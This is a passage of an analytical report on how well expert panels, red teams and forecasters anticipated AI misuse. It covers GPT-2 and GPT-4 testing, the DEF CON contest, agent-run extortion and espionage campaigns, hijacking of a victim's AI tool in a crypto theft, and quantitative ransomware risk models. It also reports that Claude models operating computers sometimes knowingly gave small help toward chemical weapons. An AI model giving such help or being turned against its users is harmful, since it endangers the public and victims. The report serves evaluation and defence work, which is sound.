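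The delegates' rating of stalking suggests how they might have rated such images if the list had included them. They placed stalking near the bottom because, in Greatrix's summary, it was extremely damaging to individuals but "could not operate at scale". That confuses the harm one offender can do with the harm all offenders do together. One stalker can follow only a few people, and one fake picture usually humiliates one person. But thousands of offenders can use the same app, each against somebody he knows, and the total harm grows with their number.

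Caldwell and colleagues correctly argue in their paper that digital crimes are easy to copy and that criminals can share and sell their techniques, so people without much skill can commit them. The delegates accepted that reasoning for phishing, where one offender attacks many victims, but they don't seem to have applied it to crimes in which many offenders each attack one victim. A low rating for harm would then have kept sexual images near the bottom under the severity formula, however easy they were to make and however hard to stop.

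Caldwell and colleagues also admit that current events shaped the ratings, particularly worries about election interference, disinformation and the decline of liberal democracy. They add that some of these worries might be short-lived or parochial. One such event occurred during the workshop, when news broke that OpenAI was withholding a text generator because it might be too dangerous to release. The paper cites this in support of the high rating for fake news. Another came two months earlier, when drones closed Gatwick airport.

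But sexual deepfakes had been in the news too. In 2018 somebody used one to try to silence the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. Current events can explain why fake news ranked so high, but not why sexual images were missing. The choice of participants is a more likely reason. The organisations that Caldwell and colleagues name include a retail association and a company that sells face verification, but no child-protection charity and no group that helps victims of sexual abuse. Including a relevant organisation was evidently not enough, though, because the National Crime Agency sent somebody, and it investigates child abuse as well as fraud and hacking.

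Someone who used the ranking to decide what to test, working down from the top, would have checked whether a model could imitate a daughter's voice on the telephone, but would have had no reason to check whether it could make a fake nude from her photograph. The delegates might still deserve partial credit for the forecast, since they counted damage to reputations as a harm, and fake sexual images could be classed as audio and video impersonation.

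## Red-teaming of AI models compared with the misuse that followed

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the text generator that made the news during the UCL workshop, in February 2019. Over the next nine months it released four versions, from smallest to largest, and worked with outside researchers to find out how people might misuse them. It recruited a much larger group to test GPT-4, and in 2023 more than 2,000 people at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make chatbots misbehave. These testers had an advantage over most of the earlier panels and workshops because they could try the technology itself.

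### GPT-2 and the missing spammers

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for evidence by giving access to four institutions already studying related problems. Cornell tested whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use the model. The universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text.

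The Cornell researchers showed readers the best fake news stories that GPT-2 had written. Readers found stories from a medium-sized version credible about 66% of the time. That rose to about 75% for the two largest versions, close to the rate for real New York Times articles. The Middlebury team trained the model further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent text for each.

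These experiments measured what the model could do. To find out how offenders would use it, OpenAI consulted security experts and officials and watched online forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential offenders into three tiers: unskilled people, competent programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. They found some people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anybody was writing the code. These people seemed to understand little about the technology. Government hackers were the most likely to have the means and the motive, but they don't plan operations in public forums.

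OpenAI checked for misuse again with its next model, GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI had found no successful misuse of language models by low- and mid-skilled offenders since GPT-2. Discussion of misuse had risen and fallen with press coverage. Professional threat analysts had also seen no change in the operations of government hackers.

The warning was a false alarm for GPT-2 itself. The model was too unreliable to save a spammer much work. OpenAI's caution can't explain the lack of misuse, because anyone could download the largest version from November 2019 onward.

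Solaiman and colleagues made a better forecast when they expected somebody to build a public interface for generating text at scale. They thought it would let unskilled people do harm, as easy-to-use apps had already done for deepfakes. They called this a substantial threat but said its timing was hard to predict. OpenAI built such an interface itself, first for GPT-3 in 2020 and then for everyone with ChatGPT in November 2022.

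### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. It chose people for their research or experience in areas where it already saw a risk or where users were showing interest. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, disinformation, biological and nuclear risk, chemistry, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI described the work in the system card, the safety document it published with GPT-4 in March 2023.

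OpenAI conceded that this method favoured people with advanced degrees or industry careers and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought the method probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Few people chosen this way would have spent their careers investigating fraud.

The experts reported that GPT-4 could draft phishing emails and, with a human editor, write propaganda about as well as a person. They found it no better than existing hacking tools at scouting a target, exploiting a weakness or moving through a network, partly because it made things up and could process only a limited amount of text at once. One tester connected the model to search and chemistry tools and found that together they could identify purchasable alternatives to a known compound. Red teams can therefore test combinations of products, but only those that somebody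 thinks to try.

### The contest at DEF CON

The Generative Red Team Challenge in August 2023 was barely selective about who took part, and ITPro Today describes it as open to hackers and the general public. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 2,244 participants and lists eight organisations whose models they tested, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the event with White House support.

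*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reported that participants could win a graphics card and had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, which is less than two and a half minutes per task. The tasks concerned false information, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). CyberScoop reported that the contest exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems.

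The contest could show that a model would produce a harmful answer, but the organisers had chosen which harms to test. In Gaikwad's terms, 2,244 people were searching a known list, and the rules gave them no reason to add to it. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that the organisers at Humane Intelligence warned against relying on such events alone, and it notes that the contest covered only text. The next year's event replaced the search for single prompts with something closer to a realistic evaluation. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) still found open questions about how to do red-teaming and what it can achieve.

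### From assistants to agents

The first detailed reports of misuse were undramatic. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI described five government-linked hacking groups that had used chatbots for research, translation and help with code. In May OpenAI described five influence operations, none of which had gained much of an audience. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied about 200 press reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024 and found that most cases took little technical skill.

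By mid-2025 offenders were using agents to carry out whole operations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a campaign that may have hit 17 or more organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent looked for vulnerable networks, helped to break in and chose which files to take. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much they could pay, and wrote a ransom note for each. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files but didn't lock the victims out of them.

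Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a group working for the Chinese state. The attackers pursued about 30 targets and automated 80–90% of the intrusion work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that they breached only a small number of those targets. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down but didn't stop them. GPT-4's testers had noticed the same weakness.

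Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group used agents to register domains, set up servers and send phishing emails. The group had more than 20 targets, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026). In several cases agents did the scouting, the break-in and the theft, while people mostly chose the targets and read the results. Another operation ran a network of fake dating apps to defraud users, and an Iran-linked one used Claude to help target American naval forces, as Basu (2026) reports in *Anthropic report*. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions other cases tied to China and Yemen.

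### What the testers had foreseen

The table compares the main kinds of misuse with what the three exercises covered. "Unforeseen" means the idea is absent from their published results, though someone else may have had it.

| Misuse | In the three exercises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails written with AI | OpenAI saw people discuss it in 2019, and GPT-4's testers tried it | Foreseen |
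| AI-written propaganda | A main fear about GPT-2 | Foreseen, but the early campaigns had less effect than feared |
| Intrusions run mostly by agents | GPT-4's testers studied hacking and found the model little help | Foreseen, but on a much smaller scale |
| Ransoms set by an agent that reads the victim's accounts | Absent | Unforeseen |
| North Koreans who hold programming jobs with AI's help | Absent | Unforeseen |
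| Hijacking of a victim's own AI tool | Absent | Unforeseen |

GPT-4's testers were right that the model was no better than existing tools at certain hacking tasks. But less than two and a half years after OpenAI published their results, a criminal was using an agent to do those tasks. A developer who used the results in 2023 to decide which crimes mattered would have given hacking too low a priority. The testers had no reason to prevent this mistake, because OpenAI had asked them to examine GPT-4, not to predict how good its successors would be.

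The North Korean case shows a different kind of omission. The country sends programmers to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities, and their salaries help pay for its weapons programmes. These workers used to need years of training, but Anthropic found that some now seemed unable to write code or a professional message without Claude. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of their activity, and general programming made up another 26%. Almost any honest programmer makes the same requests, so a test that counts how often a model agrees to harmful requests would have missed this misuse.

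Somebody could have told OpenAI about this crime, because the American government published a warning about North Korean IT workers in May 2022, three months before the testing of GPT-4 began. Knowing about sanctions would have been more useful than knowing a great deal about language models, since a sanctions investigator might well have asked what would happen if such workers no longer needed to be good at their jobs.

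The testers partly missed the extortion campaign in the same way. Reading a victim's financial accounts to set a ransom is a routine business task, and ransomware gangs had already done it by hand. The testers had checked whether a model could break into a network, but negotiators who deal with ransomware gangs would have known how much of the work comes after the break-in.

### The theft from Binance

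In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest theft in which an AI tool is known to have played a part. The thieves didn't need any AI of their own. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it.

On 3 November, Binance published an account of the attack. The attack began in June, when an engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool, according to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*. Binance noticed this and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. In September, they invited a second engineer to interview for a fake job and got him to download a coding test that contained malware.

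On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' machines, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to send commands to the service that approves withdrawals. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion.

Experts disagreed at once about what was new in the Binance theft. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted Eric Schiffer's warning of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking". Other experts suspected that the attackers had used AI to research their targets and deceive employees, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). They inferred this from the attack's precision,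 and nobody has confirmed it. In the same article, Ari Redbord of the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs called the theft "an inflection point" because North Korea had stolen about as much in one evening as in the previous six years.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argued the opposite in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal said the novelty was "not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did." The fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials were old methods, and none of them needed a model. Greig (2026) supports this part of the argument in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reporting that the tactics resembled dozens of earlier North Korean attacks and that Binance had stopped 57 suspected attempts that year, some of which used fake job offers.

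Segal is right that an attacker without AI can do this much damage. But hijacking a victim's AI tool wasn't new. In August 2025 somebody slipped malicious code into Nx, a popular tool for programmers, and the code tried to make AI assistants on victims' computers search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Security researchers had by then been demonstrating ways to hijack AI assistants for years. The size of the Binance theft was new, but it's unclear how much of that was due to the AI tool, because attackers who control one engineer's computer have often reached colleagues' machines without AI.

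The case still matters to people who design misuse evaluations, because these usually test what a model will do for a dishonest user. At Binance, the attackers used the victim's own tool from a real employee's computer, so their commands would probably have looked like an ordinary customer's to whichever company supplied the underlying model.

### What a test of a model can show

Red-teaming is most reliable as a measure of what a given model can do now. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release generally. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. But it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Both results can help a company decide how to spend its security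 budget.

Tests can also show that a model helps with requests it should refuse. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that two Claude models, when operating a computer, had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. Anthropic could act on that result without knowing whether any criminal would make such a request.

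None of these results indicates which crimes offenders will choose. The 73% is equally consistent with a wave of espionage, a wave of extortion or hardly any change. Similarly, the demonstrations of the 1990s showed which attacks were possible but not which would be profitable. In its 2026 report, Anthropic argues that commentators worry too much about AI that writes new exploits. It sees more danger in agents that make every stage of an attack faster and cheaper, and the extortion and espionage cases support this view.

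Testing a single model is also a poor way to find crimes that combine several products. The Binance thieves needed an advertisement, a recruitment site, an internal AI tool and a service for approving withdrawals. The team responsible for any one of these could have tested it thoroughly and still missed the crime. Tests can also be too short. A contestant at DEF CON had 50 minutes, while the thieves worked for five months.

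### How far to trust the threat reports

All the comparisons with later misuse depend on what companies have detected and chosen to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. As a result, the report has about 40 pages on influence operations, 37 on hacking and four on scams and fraud, although fraud is surely far more common than espionage. Ranking crimes by their coverage in the report would therefore give the wrong order of frequency.

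A developer sees only what happens on its own service, so it has no record of criminals who run its freely downloadable model on their own computers. Anthropic reports that its most powerful models, Fable and the Mythos class, appear in only one of the cases, which concerned copying the model. Safeguards and restricted access may have kept offenders out, or the offenders who got in may have been better at hiding.

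The companies also have an interest in how the reports read, because a detailed account of a foiled attack makes a developer look vigilant and its product powerful. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) repeats the company's statement that lone individuals can now create threats that weren't possible a year earlier. The extortion case is good evidence that one person with an agent can do the work of a team, but Anthropic is the only source for most of the details. Several security researchers complained that the espionage report lacked the technical details others would need to check it or look for the same attackers.

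Evidence from outside the AI companies also has problems. Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, found that posts about AI crime tools on the forums and channels it watched rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*). Such posts are mostly talk and advertising, and OpenAI's experience in 2019 suggests that talk can follow the news. Halcyon's more useful finding is that most of the offers were for stolen accounts or altered versions of commercial AI services, with prices starting at ten cents. If criminals mostly use the same models as everyone else, the developers of those models are at least testing the right products.

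### Who tests the models now

Developers have recruited red-teamers more widely since GPT-4. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers of the most capable models to use outside evaluators. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how OpenAI works with outside specialists and uses their findings in its evaluations and risk assessments.

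OpenAI has recruited some of its testers through an open call, launched in September 2023, to join a testing network. It asked for people in more than 20 fields, and some members might work as little as five to ten hours a year. The fields included child safety and finance but not policing. No organisation specialising in child safety or finance was at the Oxford workshop. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries.

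For red-teaming, Anthropic has often turned to organisations that already deal with a particular harm. In 2024 it described working with Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, and working on election threats with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. This brings in people who see real cases, but only for harms the developer has already identified.

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that more than 400 outside testers had worked on GPT-5. To test whether the model would help somebody plan a violent attack, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. Their experience was much more relevant to the crime than that of most of GPT-4's testers. They mainly compared GPT-5's answers with an older model's, without knowing which was which, and judged which were safer.

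## Expert panels that put numbers on AI misuse, 2025 and 2026

A red team that finds a model can solve most of a set of hacking puzzles still doesn't know how much crime will follow. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how to manage the risks of AI, tried to estimate this from such test results using expert judgment. Murray and colleagues set out the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading power.

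### From a break-in to a yearly loss

For each kind of attack, the team calculated the expected loss in a year by multiplying four numbers:

$$\text{loss}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

They did this first for a world in which AI is no use to criminals, and then estimated how AI would change each number.

Human experts made the second set of estimates for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small firms with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10–50 million. The attacker is a gang of about ten people that has about $1 million and rents its ransomware from a larger group. The gang gets in through a known flaw in a web application, copies the victim's data, locks the files and demands a ransom.

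To estimate the probability of success, the team split the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. The gang has to succeed at every step, so the team multiplied the probabilities of the steps, each of which assumes that the gang has completed the earlier steps.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target and prepare the tools | 100% | 100% |
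| Break in | 60% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 21% |
| Map the network | 85% | 17.9% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 11.6% |
| Collect the data | 90% | 10.4% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90% | 9.4% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 8.0% |
| Lock the files | 80% | 6.4% |

A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million on average. Most of that is the $650,000 cost of recovery. The rest is an average ransom of $165,000, because the team assumed that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. With ten gangs making 200 attempts a year each, the expected loss is

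$$10\times200\times0.064\times\$0.8\text{ million}\approx\$102\text{ million a year}$$

Nobody has counted these gangs, so Murray and colleagues started from an estimate of 700 groups that rent ransomware and assumed that 200 were the right size. Of those 200, they assumed that 40% attack firms of this size, that 40% of that group both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves nine or ten gangs. The team's range was one to 40, and that range alone moves the estimated yearly loss from about $10 million to about $410 million.

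As a check, they scaled the ransom payments up to all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis had counted $813 million for 2024, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. But the check covers only ransoms, and recovery costs make up about 80% of the damage in the model.

### From hacking puzzles to uplift

The team measured AI's abilities with Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Each expert read the description of a task and imagined that the gang had an AI system able to do that task and every easier one. The expert then estimated quantities such as the gang's chance of breaking in with that system's help. The panel followed the IDEA protocol.

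In each round, each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities for each of five tasks per benchmark. To save work, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

The benchmarks fit some steps badly. The team used Cybench for ransom negotiations because some of its puzzles test cryptography, and strong encryption might help the gang bargain. However, the puzzles don't involve persuading anybody. The team concedes that neither benchmark is ideal for this step, and that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with performance on either.

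Placing a real AI model on the scale was also awkward. The best model on BountyBench had found five flaws, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. They added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of ranks starting at 1 with a smaller total. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, they treated the model as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder, but it had missed 12 of those 14 and found three harder ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. The experts were in effect judging a gang whose AI assistant was rather different from any that existed.

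The panel also considered AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. Soon afterwards, in February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks in one of them, Cybench, when allowed repeated attempts.

### Where the nine experts disagreed

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, of whom nine took part. They disagreed much more about the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success at each step, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about gangs, attempts and damage also grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

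To combine the answers, the team turned each expert's ranges into probability distributions. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew one value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Drawing all the values from one expert keeps a pessimist's answers together, so the result reflects both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

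For quantities such as the number of gangs, the team used the PERT distribution. Its mean depends on the lowest possible value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest possible value *b*:

$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

If the number of gangs were at least one, most likely ten and at most 40, the mean would be 13.5. A high upper limit therefore raises the expected loss even when the most likely value stays the same. In the human panel, this effect pushed the mean loss above the 75th percentile of the distribution. An official who quoted only the mean would be relying heavily on the worst possibilities.

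Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average have good reason to give wide ranges. Some did, but others were about as confident far from the average as close to it. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average ran from 0.08 for one panellist to 0.8 for another. Some answers also appeared to be mistakes. One estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the starting value. On a panel of nine, one such answer can noticeably change a result.

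The experts' reasons are more useful to a test designer than their numbers. On whether AI would create more gangs, some argued that the main obstacle isn't technical. LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, for example. Others thought that newcomers could use old published code without joining a service, but they would lack a name that victims recognise and fear. To estimate the number of attempts, experts weighed faster searches for flaws against the police attention that more attacks would attract.

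Ransom negotiation was one of the steps experts disagreed about most. An AI system could search stolen data for something to threaten the victim with, and could write for gangs whose English is poor. But company policy often decides whether a victim pays, and the police have professional negotiators. Hacking benchmarks don't measure any of this, but a test could measure how well a model estimates what a victim can afford from stolen financial records. A criminal used Claude Code for this in 2025.

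### What the loss estimates leave out

Murray and colleagues warn against treating their results as forecasts. They assumed that offenders can bypass all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt, and both assumptions raise the estimated loss.

In the paper on method, Murray and colleagues argue that numbers have the advantage of being easier to prove wrong than words like "significantly". If a panel predicts ten times the damage and the yearly statistics show no change, reviewers know that something in the model was wrong. This works for a tenfold increase, but nobody could confidently attribute a doubling to AI, because ransomware losses also swing widely without it. In the surveys behind the model, the average ransom payment rose to 2.6 times its previous level in one year and halved in another.

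The method also can't handle crimes that nobody commits yet, because their starting value is zero and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. The team acknowledged that entirely new attacks need a different approach. When they chose the nine, they favoured kinds of attack that were already common.

### Language models as panellists

For the other eight kinds of attack, SaferAI replaced the panel with a language model playing five security specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible values. Only seven of the nine risk models showed more risk with the AI of late 2025. Estimated risk fell for state espionage, partly because the simulated experts predicted that unreliable tools would slow skilled hackers down. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the original ranges. This cut off the upper tail and lowered the mean, so some of the apparent fall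 in risk came from how they expressed uncertainty.

Simulated panels are attractive because human panels can be slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. Their simulated experts predicted AI agents' scores on hacking benchmarks well, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98 for the two strongest models.

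They then hid the names of the agents and benchmarks to check what those predictions depended on, and the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. (Always guessing the average of the remaining agents' scores produces a negative correlation, because leaving out a high score lowers that average.) Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy. The simulated experts' predictions therefore relied mainly on information about which AI models are strong. That is a sensible way to predict a test score, but it is little help in predicting whether a new ransomware gang will find partners.

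Questions of that kind have no known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels had estimated an attacker's chance of developing working malware with help from AI at five levels of ability. The chance without AI was 25%.

| Comparison | Average difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human panel A and human panel B | 16.6 |
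| GPT-5.1 and human panel A | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and human panel A | 12.8 |

GPT-5.1's estimates were close to panel A's, but the same figures imply that they differed from panel B's by at least 11.6 points on average, and nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. If humans and models rely on the same published reports, they may also share the reports' errors. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat agreement with experts as supporting evidence, not as proof.

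Agreement within a simulated panel means even less. In the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by only 0.5 after they saw feedback. Giving the same character to a different model changed the answer by 4.8 points. Five characters played by one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. The choice of model can even change whether the simulated estimates are above or below the human ones. SaferAI's simulated experts, played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated quantities such as the number of attackers at as much as 70% below the human estimates. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were above the human ones when the imagined AI was very capable.

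Simulated panels did help find a badly worded question. The ransomware briefing gave the share of victims who pay and the average amount they pay, $550,000. The question was about that average, but most of the simulated experts multiplied it by the share who pay and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Organisers could use a cheap trial run like this to catch ambiguities before consulting human experts.

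### A panel of 272 experts on 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 broad risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The survey ran for three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. SaferAI's study was much narrower and more detailed, with nine people answering questions about one crime.

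For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to, for example, democracy. For "weapons and cyberattacks", the experts put the probability of catastrophe at 21% on average, or 12% if governments and companies took "pragmatic" measures. More than a quarter of the panel ranked this risk among their three greatest concerns, a larger share than for any other risk.

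The 21% is of very little use to someone designing a misuse evaluation, because a test needs a particular offender, a task for the AI system and a definition of success, and the category specifies none of them. It covers writing malware, designing biological weapons, building autonomous weapons and using any of these to cause mass harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it includes both national weapons programmes and individuals with off-the-shelf AI tools.

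Averaging also hides which threats the experts had in mind. Suppose one expert gives a state's cyberattack on a power grid an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe and an engineered epidemic a 2% chance, and another expert gives the reverse. If only one of the two events can happen, both experts put the total chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and the average is also 20%. That figure doesn't show that the first expert would want to test a model's ability to attack industrial control systems, while the second would want to test its ability to help in a virology laboratory.

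The categories also overlap. The panel gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong under either heading. The fall from 21% to 12% doesn't help anyone choose a safeguard, because the organisers deliberately left the "pragmatic" measures vague and experts may have imagined different ones.

The probabilities are probably not well calibrated. The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues rightly caution against combining the risks like this, because one disaster could count under several of them, but even if the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be more than one in five. They also note that the panellists had no proven record as forecasters,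 that worried people may be more likely to volunteer, and that experts rated only risks within their own fields.

The panel was meant to help governments and companies set priorities among very different problems, and finer categories would have made an already long survey unmanageable. A research funder could reasonably use the ranking to divide money between research on weapons and research on privacy, but the worries it ranks are too broad to serve as a list of things to test.

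### Forecasts that have already come due

The loss estimates depend on conditions that may never hold exactly, and the catastrophe forecasts run to 2030. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be checked much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that works with Philip Tetlock, has collected several of these forecasts and compared them with what happened.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 trained forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Specialists thought that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, combined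 with safeguards on AI models, would then lower the risk to about 0.4%.

The institute also asked when AI would reach that level. The median specialist expected it around 2030, and the median trained forecaster a few years later. Most of them had answered by early 2025. Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to write the virology test, then showed that OpenAI's o3 model, released that April, performed as well as the top team. Both groups had correctly identified a capability worth watching for, but their median dates were at least four years too late. A developer who relied on those dates to schedule testing would have tested for the capability too late.

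By the specialists' own reasoning, the yearly risk had therefore already risen fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Nobody will be able to check this for a long time, because 20 months without such an epidemic is almost equally likely at either rate. The chance of having none between April 2025 and December 2026 was about 98% at 1.5% a year and more than 99% at 0.3%.

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which trained forecasters and specialists predicted developments in AI and other fields. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) gives the probabilities they had assigned to four achievements that AI reached by the summer of 2025.

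| What AI achieved | Trained forecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, the trained forecasters get a Brier score of 0.82 and the specialists get 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. But the four results aren't independent, because one burst of progress in language models produced all of them. Across all the tournament's questions, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

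The trained forecasters were chosen for their past accuracy, but they did worse on AI. They may have assumed that AI would change as slowly as technology usually does, an assumption that works in most fields until one suddenly speeds up. The specialists' higher numbers were more accurate here, but that doesn't make their higher estimates of catastrophe more believable. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term danger they saw.

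### The trial of 153 novices

The biology specialists assumed that an AI system as good as expert virologists on a written test would make a deliberate epidemic more likely. It could do so, for example, by helping untrained people do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs provide such help.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

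The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

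That is well short of five times, but the two figures measure different things. The specialists estimated the chance of an epidemic, which also depends on how many people try, and they had to consider trained biologists as well as novices. Small gains can also multiply over several steps. If an attack had five steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be 5.4 times as likely to succeed.

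Still, the trial gives reason to doubt that a high test score means a model is dangerous. AI models of that generation already outscored most virologists on the written test, yet they gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. The specialists may have underestimated how soon the capability would arrive and overestimated the harm it would cause.

The models in the trial are well over a year old, and current ones are much more capable. A new trial would also need more participants, because only nine people completed the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, researchers would need about 320 novices in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

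## Choosing experts to shape tests of AI agent misuse

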